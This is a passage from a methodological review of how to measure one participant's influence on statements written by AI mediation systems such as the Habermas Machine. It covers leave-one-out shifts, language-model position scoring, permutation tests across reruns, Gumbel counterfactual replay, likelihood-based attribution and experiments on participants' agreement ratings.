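The shift is the person's weight times the gap between their opinion and the statement the others would have had without them. For example, if five people have equal weights of 0.2 and opinions at −2, −1, 1, 1 and 1, the full statement is at 0.

| Person removed | Position without them | Shift, s − s₋ᵢ |
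|---|---|---|
| The one at −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| The one at −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Any one of those at 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Removing the person at −2 moves the statement from 0 to 0.5, so their input had pulled it down by half a point. Removing someone at 1 moves it to −0.25. All five people have the same weight, but removing the person at −2 causes a shift twice as large as removing anyone else, because their opinion is further from the average. A larger shift therefore doesn't prove that the system favoured someone.

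Removing a person whose view matches the average of the others produces no shift, whatever that person's weight. If someone at 0.5, the average of the other four, takes the place of the person at −2, the statement is at 0.5 with or without them, even if the system gives them 90 percent of the weight. Unlike in the earlier case of two people who both demand funded enforcement, nobody else needs to share this person's opinion.

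The sign of the weight shows whether the person's opinion moved the statement towards them or away from them. The weight is positive when the shift is in the same direction as the gap oᵢ − s₋ᵢ, and negative when it is in the opposite direction. Under the yes-or-no rule that Zhou and colleagues used on quiz answers, a move away from the person counts as no influence, whereas a signed shift records it.

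Dividing the shift by the gap gives an estimate of the person's weight, but the estimate is reliable only for people whose stance is far from the others'. If the measured shift is wrong by 0.1 and the gap is 2.5, the estimated weight is wrong by 0.04. With a gap of 0.2, the error is 0.5, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method to choose a statement, rather than calculating an average. If its candidate statements covered every position and each member ranked them by closeness to their own opinion, the method would choose the candidate at the middle member's position, which is 1 in the example. Removing the person at −2 would change nothing, since three of the remaining four are at 1. Removing one of those three would leave two people on each side, and a tie-break would pick something between −1 and 1. The person whose removal causes the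 largest shift under averaging therefore causes none here, while removing someone in the majority can cause a large one.

The real machine combines drafting, which may blend opinions much as an average does, with an election, so its shifts could follow either pattern. The election has the clear benefit of giving people less reason to exaggerate. Under averaging, the person at −2 could write as if they were at −3 and move the statement from 0 to −0.2. Tessler and colleagues make a similar point about rules that add up the strength of people's preferences, where people may gain by overstating how much they like or dislike an option.

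### Asking a language model for the position

Political scientists have long estimated positions from texts, usually party manifestos. Early methods counted words, according to *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026). Wordscores compared the counts with those from texts whose positions were already known, while Wordfish used no reference texts. A statement of 18 words gives these methods very few words to count.

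Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, ask a language model to score each sentence of a text from 0 to 100, where 0 might mean extremely left and 100 extremely right, or to return "NA" if the sentence has nothing to do with the subject. The text's position is the average of the scores. They tested this on tweets by members of the US Congress, British party manifestos, and 36 speeches given in ten languages in a European Parliament debate about subsidies for coal mines. The speeches are the closest match to collective statements, because they all answer one practical question and are scored from anti-subsidy to pro-subsidy.

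For the best models, the correlation with human coding or senators' votes exceeded 0.90. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the work on manifestos and speeches with current models. JEV is a typed decision model, like those Lukassen and colleagues tested as judges. The table also includes the published figures for GPT-4o.

| Model | Manifestos, economic policy | Manifestos, social policy | Coal speeches |
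|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (published) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.977 | 0.952 | 0.947 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.905 |
| JEV | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Newer models have hardly changed these results, which were already close to the limit. The results are far better than the 0.64 for the embedding axis, but the comparison isn't fair because that figure is for short opinions rated by the people who wrote them, while a manifesto in this collection has about 1,000 sentences. If each sentence's score is off by 10 points at random, the average over 1,000 sentences is off by about 0.3 points. The error is about 3 points over the 12 sentences of a typical speech and about 6 over three sentences, and collective statements are at the short end of this range.

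Telling a left-wing text from a right-wing one is also easier than telling two left-wing texts apart. On single tweets, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the average human rating overall, but only 0.68 among Democrats' tweets and 0.66 among Republicans'. Human raters also agreed less within parties. Two randomly chosen raters had a correlation of 0.55 over all the tweets that GPT-4o scored, and about 0.2 within either party. S and S₋ᵢ will usually be closer together than two tweets by members of the same party, so the within-party figures are more relevant, and even they may be too high. Le Mens and Gallego advise against treating their high correlations as a reason to skip validation.

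### Scores that bunch together

A small shift can also go undetected because models give some scores more often than others. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had five models rate texts from 1 to 9 on qualities such as how negative a campaign advertisement was. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models often give multiples of 5 or 10. If S and S₋ᵢ both score 75, the participant's measured shift is 0, but a slight change to one of them could raise its score to 80 and make the shift 5. The models often agreed only moderately with one another, even within one developer's family, so scores from different models shouldn't be subtracted from each other.

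One remedy uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. With P(k) for the probability of answer k, the score is

Σ k · P(k) / Σ P(k)

where both sums run over the numbers on the scale. Suppose that for S the model gives a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and for S₋ᵢ it gives a 7 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1. It would answer 7 both times, but the weighted scores are 7.4 and 7.1, so the shift is 0.3. Licht and colleagues found that this weighting produced better measurements than taking the model's answer at face value. Their texts concerned fear of immigration, negativity and grandstanding, which aren't positions on a policy, but the bunching is a habit of the models and seems likely to carry over.

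The probabilities aren't always available or informative. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, OpenAI returns probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens at each position for GPT-6 Luna, and none if the model reasons first, while Anthropic doesn't report any. When Luna judged which of two European parties was more right-wing, 74 percent of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, so weighting by them would change very little. For the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, 16 percent were that extreme.

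Another remedy is to ask which of two texts agrees more with the question and to calculate a scale from the answers. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, in which text i beats text j with probability

e^zᵢ / (e^zᵢ + e^zⱼ)

and the z values are the positions. Licht and colleagues found that comparisons also did better than unweighted scores. A group of five has six texts (S and five counterfactual versions), which make 15 pairs, or 30 questions if the model sees each pair in both orders. But if the model's answers form a perfectly consistent ranking, no finite z values fit them best, and the distances come from whatever extra assumption the analyst adds. The comparisons then show who moved the statement up and who moved it down, but not by how much.

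*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) uses both kinds of question to check a model's scores. More than 1,500 crowdworkers judged arguments one at a time to identify the political ones, and in pairs to test the model's ordering of their positions. Separating the two tasks is sensible because deciding whether a sentence bears on the question at all can matter more than its exact score.

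### The speed-limit statement on an axis

The scores below are invented, on an axis from −3 to 3, and show what a careful reader might give.

| Version | 20 mph limit near schools? | Lower limits elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | −2 |
| A (paraphrase) | 1 | −2 |
| B (reversed stance) | −2 | −2 |
| C (condition gone) | 2 | −2 |
| D (concern added) | 1, or a little less | −2 |

On the question about schools, B differs from S by three points and A doesn't differ from S. Word counts and several embedding models got this result wrong. On the question about other roads, B doesn't differ from S, so a team that had chosen that question would report that the participant whose removal reversed the school policy had no influence.

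The model's instructions determine whether the measure detects the condition lost in version C. In the coal debate, Le Mens and Gallego told the model that a strong pro-subsidy position meant subsidies without an end date, and a weaker one meant extending limited support until 2018. A similar definition for speed limits could reserve the highest scores for support that doesn't depend on funding. Without such a definition, a model may well classify both S and C as "in favour" and give them the same score.

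Even when the score does change, the direction may surprise the participant. C scores higher than S, so the participant who insisted on funded enforcement appears to have pulled the group away from the limit. This axis counts a condition as reluctance, but the participant may want the limit as much as anyone and simply not believe in one that nobody enforces.

Version D is the hardest case because its score can depend on a single "NA". Suppose a model gives S a score of 80 out of 100 on the school question. If it marks D's extra sentence about longer journeys "NA", meaning irrelevant to the question, D also scores 80 and the person who raised the concern has a shift of zero. If it scores the sentence 30, as mild opposition, D's average falls to 55 and the shift is 25 points, although the policy is the same.

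Models differ on which texts express a position. Of the 899 tweets in the test by Le Mens and Gallego, GPT-4 Turbo assigned a position to 469, GPT-4o to 557 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 840. Instructions can also help. Those for the coal debate counted arguments about jobs and energy security as pro-subsidy, so by the same logic a worry about journeys would count as opposition to the limit.

Scoring the whole statement at once, instead of sentence by sentence, avoids giving one short sentence half the weight. Le Mens and Gallego tried this with manifestos, and the scores were worse at separating manifestos of the same party. On senators' tweets it made no significant difference. A text of a few sentences is easier to process than a manifesto, so either method seems reasonable, as long as the team uses the same one for S and S₋ᵢ.

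### Several questions, or no side taken

A broader question, such as "Should speed limits be lower?", wouldn't solve the problem of choosing between schools and other roads. S supports lower limits near schools and opposes them elsewhere, so a model might place it near the middle. It might place a statement with the opposite positions there too. The measured shift between the two statements would then be about zero, even though both positions had reversed.

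The alternative is to score each question separately, as Le Mens and Gallego did for economic and social policy. Each participant then gets a list of shifts, such as −1 on schools and 0 on other roads. Combining them into one number requires weights, and participants will disagree about those just as they do about the weights in a rubric. Blair and colleagues instead learned a projection from people's votes. Its directions come from the data, but they have no names that a participant would recognize.

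Sometimes no prepared axis fits because the group's answer is new. Tessler and colleagues call their embedding measure imperfect because common ground often involves framings that go beyond a simple combination of the opinions. In one of their published sessions, on compulsory voting, the winning statement proposed that the government invest in voluntary ways of raising turnout, which no participant had suggested. The axis can show how far that statement leans against compulsion, but it can't represent the proposal itself.

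The stance score also doesn't distinguish statements that report a disagreement from statements that express no strong view. "Some of us want the limit and others think it punishes drivers" and "We have no strong view on the limit" both belong in the middle of the axis. If removing one participant turned the first statement into the second, the score would stay the same even though the statement no longer mentioned the disagreement.

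Such a statement can also leave out how many people are on each side. If only one member opposes the limit, removing that person could turn the statement into plain support, which would be a very large shift. If two members oppose it, removing either one may cause no shift, as with the two members who demanded funded enforcement.

Reporting the spread of the sentence scores along with their average would catch some of these cases. Two sentences at 90 and 10 have the same average as two sentences at 50, but the standard deviation is 40 for the first pair and 0 for the second. This works only if the two camps' views appear in separate sentences. When one sentence contains both, as in the example about drivers, the statement has to be split into claims that the model scores separately.

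## How is the effect of a removal told apart from ordinary variation between runs?

The system drafts partly at random, so a distance between S and S₋ᵢ may be only baseline variation. Suppose the system writes S from everyone's opinions, then writes the paraphrase, version A, without one participant's text. If a second run with everyone included would also have produced A, the distance from S to A has nothing to do with that participant.

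Ordinary variation can also change what a statement says, not just its phrasing. If two kinds of candidate statement are nearly tied in the Habermas Machine's simulated election, one run may end with the funding condition and the next without it. A participant who insisted on funding might see version C after their input is removed and take it as proof of their influence, even though C would also appear in a third of the runs that include their input.

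### Comparing sets of statements

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, propose a method for separating the two, which they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. A perturbation is any change to a model's input, so removing a participant's text is one. They corrected a step of the method in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025). With five runs on each side, the corrected version works like this:

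1. Run the system five times on all the opinions and five times on all but participant i's.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of statements within the full-group set (10 pairs), and of every pair that takes one statement from each set (25 pairs).
3. Calculate how much these two collections of similarities differ.
4. Find out how often a difference that large would arise if the removal had no effect.

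The 10 similarities within the full-group set, P₀, show the baseline variation. If the removal did nothing, the 25 similarities between the sets, P₁, should look much the same. For step 3, Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P₀, P₁) = ½ · KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ · KL(P₁ ‖ M)

Here M is the average of the two distributions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they don't overlap.

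Step 4 is a permutation test. A program pools the ten statements, ignores which inputs each came from, splits them at random into two sets of five and repeats steps 2 and 3. It does this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

If the removal had no effect, all ten statements come from the same source, and the real split is no more likely than any other to separate them well. A small p means few splits separate the statements as well as the real one does. Shuffling reuses the existing statements, so it avoids generating more text, which takes most of the computation.

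### Shuffling texts instead of similarities

The 2024 paper shuffled the similarity scores between P₀ and P₁. The 2025 paper shuffled the statements instead, because the scores are correlated. Each counterfactual statement is used in five of the 25 similarity scores between the sets, so one unusual statement lowers five scores at once. A test that shuffles scores treats those five as independent evidence.

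Whether we shuffle the similarity scores or the texts can change the conclusion. Suppose the removal has no effect and we have ten statements, five in each set. Eight are nearly identical, while the other two resemble each other but not the rest. By chance, both unusual statements are in the counterfactual set. Ten of the 25 similarities between the sets are then low, and none of the 10 within the full-group set are. If we shuffle the 35 scores, a result this lopsided occurs only about 2 percent of the time, so we would probably conclude that the participant mattered. If we shuffle the texts, both unusual statements land in the counterfactual set in 56 of the 252 possible splits, so p is 0.22. A system that switches between two candidate statements across runs could easily produce this pattern.

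### What the experiments found

Rauba and colleagues tested the method by asking models a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four others (comedian, robot from the future, child, and reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS) to change them. The table shows, for six of the nine models, how many roles had p below 0.05.

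| Model | Medical roles detected | Other roles detected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The researchers conclude that larger models respond as expected and smaller ones don't, although the small Llama model did as well as GPT-3.5. Across all nine models, the test detected an effect in 7 of 36 cases for medical roles and 11 of 36 for the others. Chance alone would produce about two in each group. We can't learn much about the test's accuracy from these results, because nobody knows whether "Act as a nurse" leaves a model's answers unchanged.

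Whether the test detected an effect also depended heavily on the embedding model. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002, but all eight roles did with each of three other embedding models. The formula used in step 3 mattered too. Three versions of a measure called energy distance gave significant results for every medical role, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave none. Effect sizes were more consistent than significance results, in that the child role had the largest effect with all four embedding models.

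Longer prompts made effects harder to detect. The researchers varied the prompt from 100 to 900 tokens, and at 800 and 900 tokens no role had a significant effect. Two hundred opinions of 65 words each come to 13,000 words, so one person's effect may be very hard to find in a large group. But a role instruction differs from an opinion, and the experiment can't show whether the effect disappeared or became too small to detect.

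The researchers point out that failing to find a difference means only "no detectable semantic shift under s", where s is the similarity function. They also assume that the embeddings agree with people about which texts are equally similar. The hard triplets of Blair and colleagues show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose ordinary reruns vary between S and its paraphrase A, and the removal produces B, which reverses the meaning of S. If the embedding places B closer to S than A is, the reversal may go undetected within the baseline variation. Conversely, removing a participant whose favourite phrases appear in the statement may give a tiny p-value even though the meaning stays the same.

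Other distance measures can replace cosine similarity in step 2. Claim-level comparison is practical because a program extracts each statement's claims once and then matches them, whereas an LLM judge has to read every pair. Position scores don't require pairs. We can subtract one set's average score from the other's, keeping the sign to show the direction of the shift, and shuffle the texts as before.

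### How many runs a group needs

There are 252 ways to split ten statements into two sets of five, and one of these is the real split. The p-value therefore can't fall below 1/252, or about 0.004, however much the two sets differ and however many times the program shuffles them. With three statements in each set, the limit is 1/20, or 0.05.

This limit becomes a problem when a team tests many participants. If none of 200 participants had any effect, testing each at the 5 percent level would still give about ten false alarms on average. The actual number could be zero or much higher than ten, because all 200 tests use the same full-group statements, and an unusual set of those affects every test. A published list of "influential participants" could therefore consist of false alarms.

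The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. For 200 participants, p has to be below 0.00025. With seven runs on each side, the lowest possible p is 0.00029, so the team needs at least eight.

| Runs on each side | Possible splits | Lowest possible p | Most participants the correction allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |
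| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 3 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0040 | 12 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0011 | 46 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.00029 | 171 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.000078 | 643 |

For a group of five, five runs with everyone's input and five more for each person removed are enough, which makes 30 statements in total. For 200 participants, eight runs in place of five make 1,608 statements.

Those numbers are minimums. With eight runs and 200 participants, the real split has to be among the three most extreme of all 12,870 possible splits, so the test would miss all but very clear effects. Rauba and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed for a chosen chance of detection. By that formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting a given effect takes about 2.6 times as many runs with 200 tests as with one. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs.

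A team can use a less strict correction, commonly the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the people it flags, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm. With 200 participants and a limit of 5 percent, five runs could then suffice, provided that at least 16 participants reached the lowest possible p. This procedure seems reasonable for studying a system, but it is less suitable for telling a particular person that their input mattered.

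### A detected effect can still be tiny

The p-value depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the effect. Removing a text almost always changes some word's probability at least slightly, so with enough runs, nearly every participant's removal would have a statistically significant effect. A participant with p = 0.001 after 500 runs may have changed the statement far less than one with p = 0.08 after five.

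The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a poor measure of the size of the effect, because chance differences between two small sets of scores keep it well above zero. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it was between 0.17 and 0.25 for the medical roles, where the test had found no effect. It also rises if the removal changes only how varied the statements are.

A more readable figure is the extra distance, which subtracts the baseline variation:

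extra distance = (average distance between the sets) − ½ · (average distance within the full-group set + average distance within the counterfactual set)

Suppose the average cosine distance is 0.050 between the two sets, 0.040 within the full-group set and 0.044 within the set produced without the participant. The two within-set distances average 0.042, so the extra distance is 0.050 − 0.042 = 0.008, and more than four fifths of the apparent change was baseline variation. For a participant with no effect, the extra distance averages zero, though it can be slightly negative in a given sample. Doubling it gives the general form of the energy distance. A team should report the extra distance and its margin of error beside the p-value, but this figure still has all the faults of the distance measure used to calculate it.

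### The order of the opinions

Removing the second of five opinions also moves the third into second place. If a system gives more weight to opinions near the top of the list, part of the measured effect comes from the new order and not from the missing opinion.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* is inconsistent about whether the order of opinions affects AI-written summaries. Its abstract claims an effect, and Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) cite the study for that claim in *Position*, but a test in its appendix found none. Pei and Pentland are co-authors of both papers. In the test, GPT-5-mini and a version of Qwen3 summarized 500 and 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and the researchers scored how well the summaries represented the opinion at each place in the list. The scores varied along the list with no consistent trend, and the researchers conclude that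 position isn't a major source of bias in their setting.

The test deserves more weight than the abstract or the citation, so this study isn't good evidence for an order effect. It doesn't rule one out in small groups either, because it tested for a general advantage of early or late places in very long lists and didn't check whether the same five opinions in a different order produce a different statement. A simple precaution is to shuffle the opinions before every run, both with and without the person's input. Any effect of order then becomes part of the baseline variation, which makes that variation somewhat larger.

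### Replaying the same random choices

Repeating the runs averages out the noise. Another approach is to make the system's random choices the same with and without the participant.

For each possible next token, a language model calculates a score called a logit, and the logits determine the probabilities. A program normally draws a token according to those probabilities. The Gumbel-max trick samples from the same probabilities by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. These random numbers are separate from the model's calculation, so the program can store them and reuse them after the prompt changes.

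Suppose that after "near schools" the model can only continue with "if" or a full stop. The probability of "if" is 0.6 with all the opinions and 0.5 without one participant's. Two independent runs would continue differently half the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). If both runs used the same random numbers, they would continue differently only a tenth of the time, which equals the change in probability that the removal caused.

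*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reuses a model's random numbers to pair each text with the text the model would have written after some intervention. It also gives a way to infer random numbers that could have produced an existing text, so a team could apply the method to a statement it had already published. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same idea to student writing. It records the random numbers, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the numbers, so that the new text stays similar to the original.

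Distribution-based perturbation analysis measures whether a removal changes the statements that a system *tends* to write. Replaying the random numbers estimates whether *this* statement would have been different, which is probably closer to what a participant wants to know. But the estimate depends partly on how the random numbers are used to choose the text. Other methods that preserve the same probabilities would pair the texts written with and without the person's input differently, and the model's probabilities don't show which pairing is correct.

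The noise also returns after the two versions first differ. If one continues with "if" and the other with a full stop, every later word is chosen based on different preceding text, and the stored random numbers apply to different parts of the two texts. A small early effect can therefore produce quite different endings. The result also holds for only one set of random numbers, so a careful team would repeat the comparison with several.

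Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, but it gives only the single text produced by always choosing the most probable token. That text can change when a removal lowers a token's probability only slightly, from 0.51 to 0.49, and stay the same when the drop is much larger, from 0.99 to 0.51.

### How probable the original statement was

Likelihood-based measures avoid generating a second statement. They keep S and ask how much less probable the model finds it without the participant's text. Let X be all the opinions, X₋ᵢ the opinions without participant i's, and s₁, …, s_T the tokens of S. The average log probability of S is

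ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) · Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

and participant i's score is ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X₋ᵢ). The program feeds S to the model and records the probability of each token given the ones before it. Since the model doesn't choose any words, the score has no sampling noise, and one calculation per participant is enough.

*ContextCite* (2024) uses the probability of a generated sentence to find which parts of a model's input it came from. One of its experiments, on news articles and encyclopedia questions, removes each source in turn and counts it as relevant if the sentence's probability at least doubles or falls by at least half. In a long sentence, small changes to each token are enough to meet this threshold. The probability of a 20-token sentence halves if each token becomes 3.4 percent less probable.

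*AttriBoT* (2024) describes how ContextCite scores sources without testing each one separately. The method removes random combinations of sources and records how each removal changes the sentence's probability p, converted to log(p / (1 − p)). It then fits a linear model that predicts the change based on which sources are missing, and each source's weight in that model is its score. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), the conversion makes the values easier for a linear model to predict. The fitting method, LASSO, sets many weights to zero, so it can need fewer combinations than there are sources.

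Random combinations also help when two participants share a demand, such as funded enforcement. Suppose the model's score for that clause falls by 1 only when both participants' inputs are missing. If each input is present in half of the combinations, an ordinary linear fit gives each participant ½, as the Shapley value did, rather than the 0 found by removing one participant at a time. LASSO would lower the ½ a little. It also assumes that each sentence draws on only a few sources, which is less safe for a statement meant to combine everyone's views.

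*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) uses the same principle to check whether a summary omits a particular fact. It changes that fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and measures how much less probable the unchanged summary becomes. The probability should fall more for a summary that includes the fact. The paper tests this on 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without. The facts tested include 24 qualifications, the closest the test comes to a funding condition.

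The accuracy figure is the chance that a randomly chosen summary without the fact gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one with it, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over up to three replacements per fact, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four open-weight models. The best method that used only the texts scored 0.640. Deleting the fact, which is closer to removing a participant, worked about as well as a single replacement (0.731 to 0.787), while deleting something unrelated scored near chance.

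However, rewording the fact without changing its meaning also made the summaries less probable. After the researchers subtracted this effect, accuracy fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. The comparison isn't exact, because only 76 pairs had usable rewordings, but much of the original signal evidently came from the wording. The researchers therefore describe the score as measuring how much a summary depends on the source, not whether it covers a given meaning.

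A text's probability can change without a change in meaning, because a model divides its probability among texts and several texts can mean the same thing. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which make the same recommendation but may have different probabilities. If a participant wrote "20 mph limit near schools", removing their text may make S much less probable and its paraphrase A more probable. The participant would then get a high score even though the group's position stayed the same. The score could be the same if the lost probability went to B instead, because it doesn't depend on what the system would have written in place of S.

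The measure also needs token probabilities, which some developers don't provide. A team could calculate them with a smaller open model, but *AttriBoT* found that smaller stand-ins reproduce the original model's scores less faithfully. In a system like the Habermas Machine, the drafting model's probabilities reflect only the drafting, so a participant whose predicted ballot decided the election could have a likelihood score near zero.

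## Do participants agree less with a statement written without their input?

Repeated runs can show that a removal changed the statement, but not whether anyone minds. To find that out, researchers can ask participants how far they agree with each version and subtract one answer from the other. Let uⱼ(S) be participant j's agreement with S, for example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). If the system leaves out participant i, participant j's agreement shift is

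uⱼ(S) − uⱼ(S₋ᵢ)

A positive shift means j prefers the statement that used i's input. When j and i are the same person, the formula gives that person's own shift, uᵢ(S) − uᵢ(S₋ᵢ), which is positive if they agree less with the statement written without their input.

### From one person's rating to the group's

The table gives invented ratings of the speed-limit statements by a group of five.

| Participant | S | A | B | C | D |
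|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insists on funded enforcement | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Parent who wants the limit at any price | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Worries about longer journeys | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Opposes the limit | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Wants the limit, dislikes conditions | 6 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Mean | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

Suppose the system writes C when it leaves out the participant who insists on funding. That person's shift is 6 − 3 = 3 points, which is also the largest of any participant's. The mean shift is 0 because two others prefer the limit without a condition, and their gains cancel that person's loss.

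The mean shift in agreement helps someone choose between the two statements for the group, but it can't show whether removing the input mattered to any individual participant. The largest individual shift can show this, although in a group of 200 one careless rating can make it large.

Bakker and colleagues combine a group's ratings using a family of formulas that ranges from the mean to the rating of the least satisfied member. S and C have the same mean (4.8) and the same lowest rating (3). The Bernoulli–Nash rule, which lies between these two extremes, multiplies the n ratings and takes the nth root. It gives 4.64 for S and 4.46 for C, because one person's fall from 6 to 3 lowers the product more than the others' gains raise it.

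None of these figures measures how different the texts are. B shares nearly all its words with S, yet three people rate it four points lower. A statement proposing speed cameras outside schools would call for a different policy, but someone who gives S a 6 might give it a 6 too. So a shift of zero doesn't prove that a participant had no influence, since they may be equally happy with what the others would have written.

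People can also endorse a statement for reasons that aren't in the text. Tessler and colleagues (2024) point out that users may see a group statement as the result of a fair process without fully sharing its view. Such a person might give S and S₋ᵢ the same rating, then lower their rating of S₋ᵢ after learning that the system had ignored their input. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), critics of AI mediation often argue that endorsement isn't enough and that participants must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents their contributions.

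### Leaving out opinions without telling anyone

The opinion-exclusion analysis by Bakker and colleagues is the closest published experiment to a test of the own shift. They wanted to check that their system was using the group's opinions rather than writing statements that would please almost anyone. If the statements were that generic, people whose opinions the system had never received should agree with them as much as everyone else.

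The main evaluation had 530 participants in groups of five. They wrote opinions on political questions, then rated the system's statements for agreement and quality on seven-point scales. Some statements drew on only three or four of the group's five opinions, and the participants didn't know this. For each of these statements, the researchers subtracted the median agreement of the excluded participants from that of the included participants. For example, if four included participants gave a statement 6, 6, 5 and 4, their median would be 5.5, and an excluded participant's rating of 5 would make the gap 0.5.

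The average gap in agreement was 0.47 points (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). The gap in quality ratings was 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.25), so it may well be zero. The difference between the two gaps was statistically significant (t = 2.94, p = 0.0036). The quality ratings help check whether the excluded people were simply harsher raters, since harsher raters would probably have marked down the writing as well.

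The gap of 0.47 points is about half the step from "somewhat agree" to "agree". It may be larger when participants disagree with each other. In about half of the rounds, the whole group started on the same side of the question, so one missing opinion probably matters little there. If the gap in those rounds were zero, it would be nearly a full point in the others.

The analysis compares different people's ratings of the same statement, so it doesn't measure an agreement shift. An excluded person who gave a statement a 5 might also have given a 5 to the version that used their opinion. If the researchers chose at random whom to leave out, differences between people should average out over many groups, but the analysis still can't show how any one person's rating would have changed.

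Even on average, the gap is probably larger than the own shift in a leave-one-out comparison. If the system averages opinions, each opinion has a weight of a quarter in a statement written from four opinions and a third in one written from three, but only a fifth in the full statement. If agreement also falls in proportion to the distance between a person's opinion and the statement, a gap of 0.47 would correspond to an own shift of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

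Bakker and colleagues didn't compare the texts themselves, so their result can't show whether people's agreement fell more when the wording changed more. The ratings they collected for training could be used to test this. Each group of five rated two statements written from all the opinions and four written with one or two opinions left out. For each excluded person, an analyst could subtract their rating of a statement written without their opinion from their rating of one written with it, then compare the difference with the distance between the two texts.

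### Withholding everyone's critiques

The 2024 Habermas Machine study includes an experiment in which the same people rated both versions of a statement. In three earlier cohorts, participants had preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 percent of the time. But they had seen the revised statement later and had worked on their critiques, and either the order or the effort could have made them favour it.

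To rule this out, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 245 people in 50 groups. After writing their critiques, these participants rated and ranked statements from two versions of the machine, one that had received the critiques and one that hadn't. They ranked the statements that used the critiques higher. After controlling for length, the regression coefficient was 0.34 with a standard error of 0.12, which gives an interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.58.

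We can't compare the 0.34 directly with the 0.47 from the opinion-exclusion analysis, because only the 0.47 is in rating points. Elsewhere in the study, a coefficient of 0.31 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.36. If the same scale applies here, 0.34 corresponds to odds of about 1.4 to 1, or a 58 percent chance of preferring the statement that used the critiques.

Differences between raters can't explain this result, which is an advantage over the opinion-exclusion analysis. But this analysis removed all the critiques at once, so a single critique might account for the whole improvement. For example, four members might have written that the draft was fine while the fifth asked for funded enforcement.

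### Replacing one person's critique

No later study seems to have repeated the opinion-exclusion analysis with newer models. The closest, *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), replaced one person's critique instead of removing it. A language model read the person's opinion and the draft statement, and wrote a critique on their behalf. The mediator, a fine-tuned model like the one in the Habermas Machine, then revised the draft using this critique in place of the real one. A payoff model predicted how much the person would agree with this revision and with the one based on their real critique.

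The researchers tested this on 330 rounds of deliberation kept out of the training data. The person's predicted agreement fell significantly when a model without special training wrote the substitute critique, but fell little or not at all when the model had been fine-tuned on other participants' critiques.

A second test used a large version of PaLM 2 as an LLM judge to compare the revised statements with the originals. The differences between the substitutes were small when one critique changed. Even the weakest model's win rate was 13 percent below that of the original statement compared with itself. The difference was 30 percent when every critique was replaced. The judge's results thus differed somewhat from the payoff model's for the same replacements, and we can't tell which were more accurate without human ratings.

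Jarrett and colleagues suggest that single replacements made little difference to the judge because the mediator tends to disregard outlier critiques. This seems at odds with the finding that revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. Both could be true if the mediator responds to objections that two people share and ignores those that only one person makes. A lone dissenter's own shift would then be near zero because the mediator had never taken up their point.

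Replacing a critique is also different from removing it. A bad substitute adds demands that the person never made, so their agreement can fall even if their real critique had no effect.

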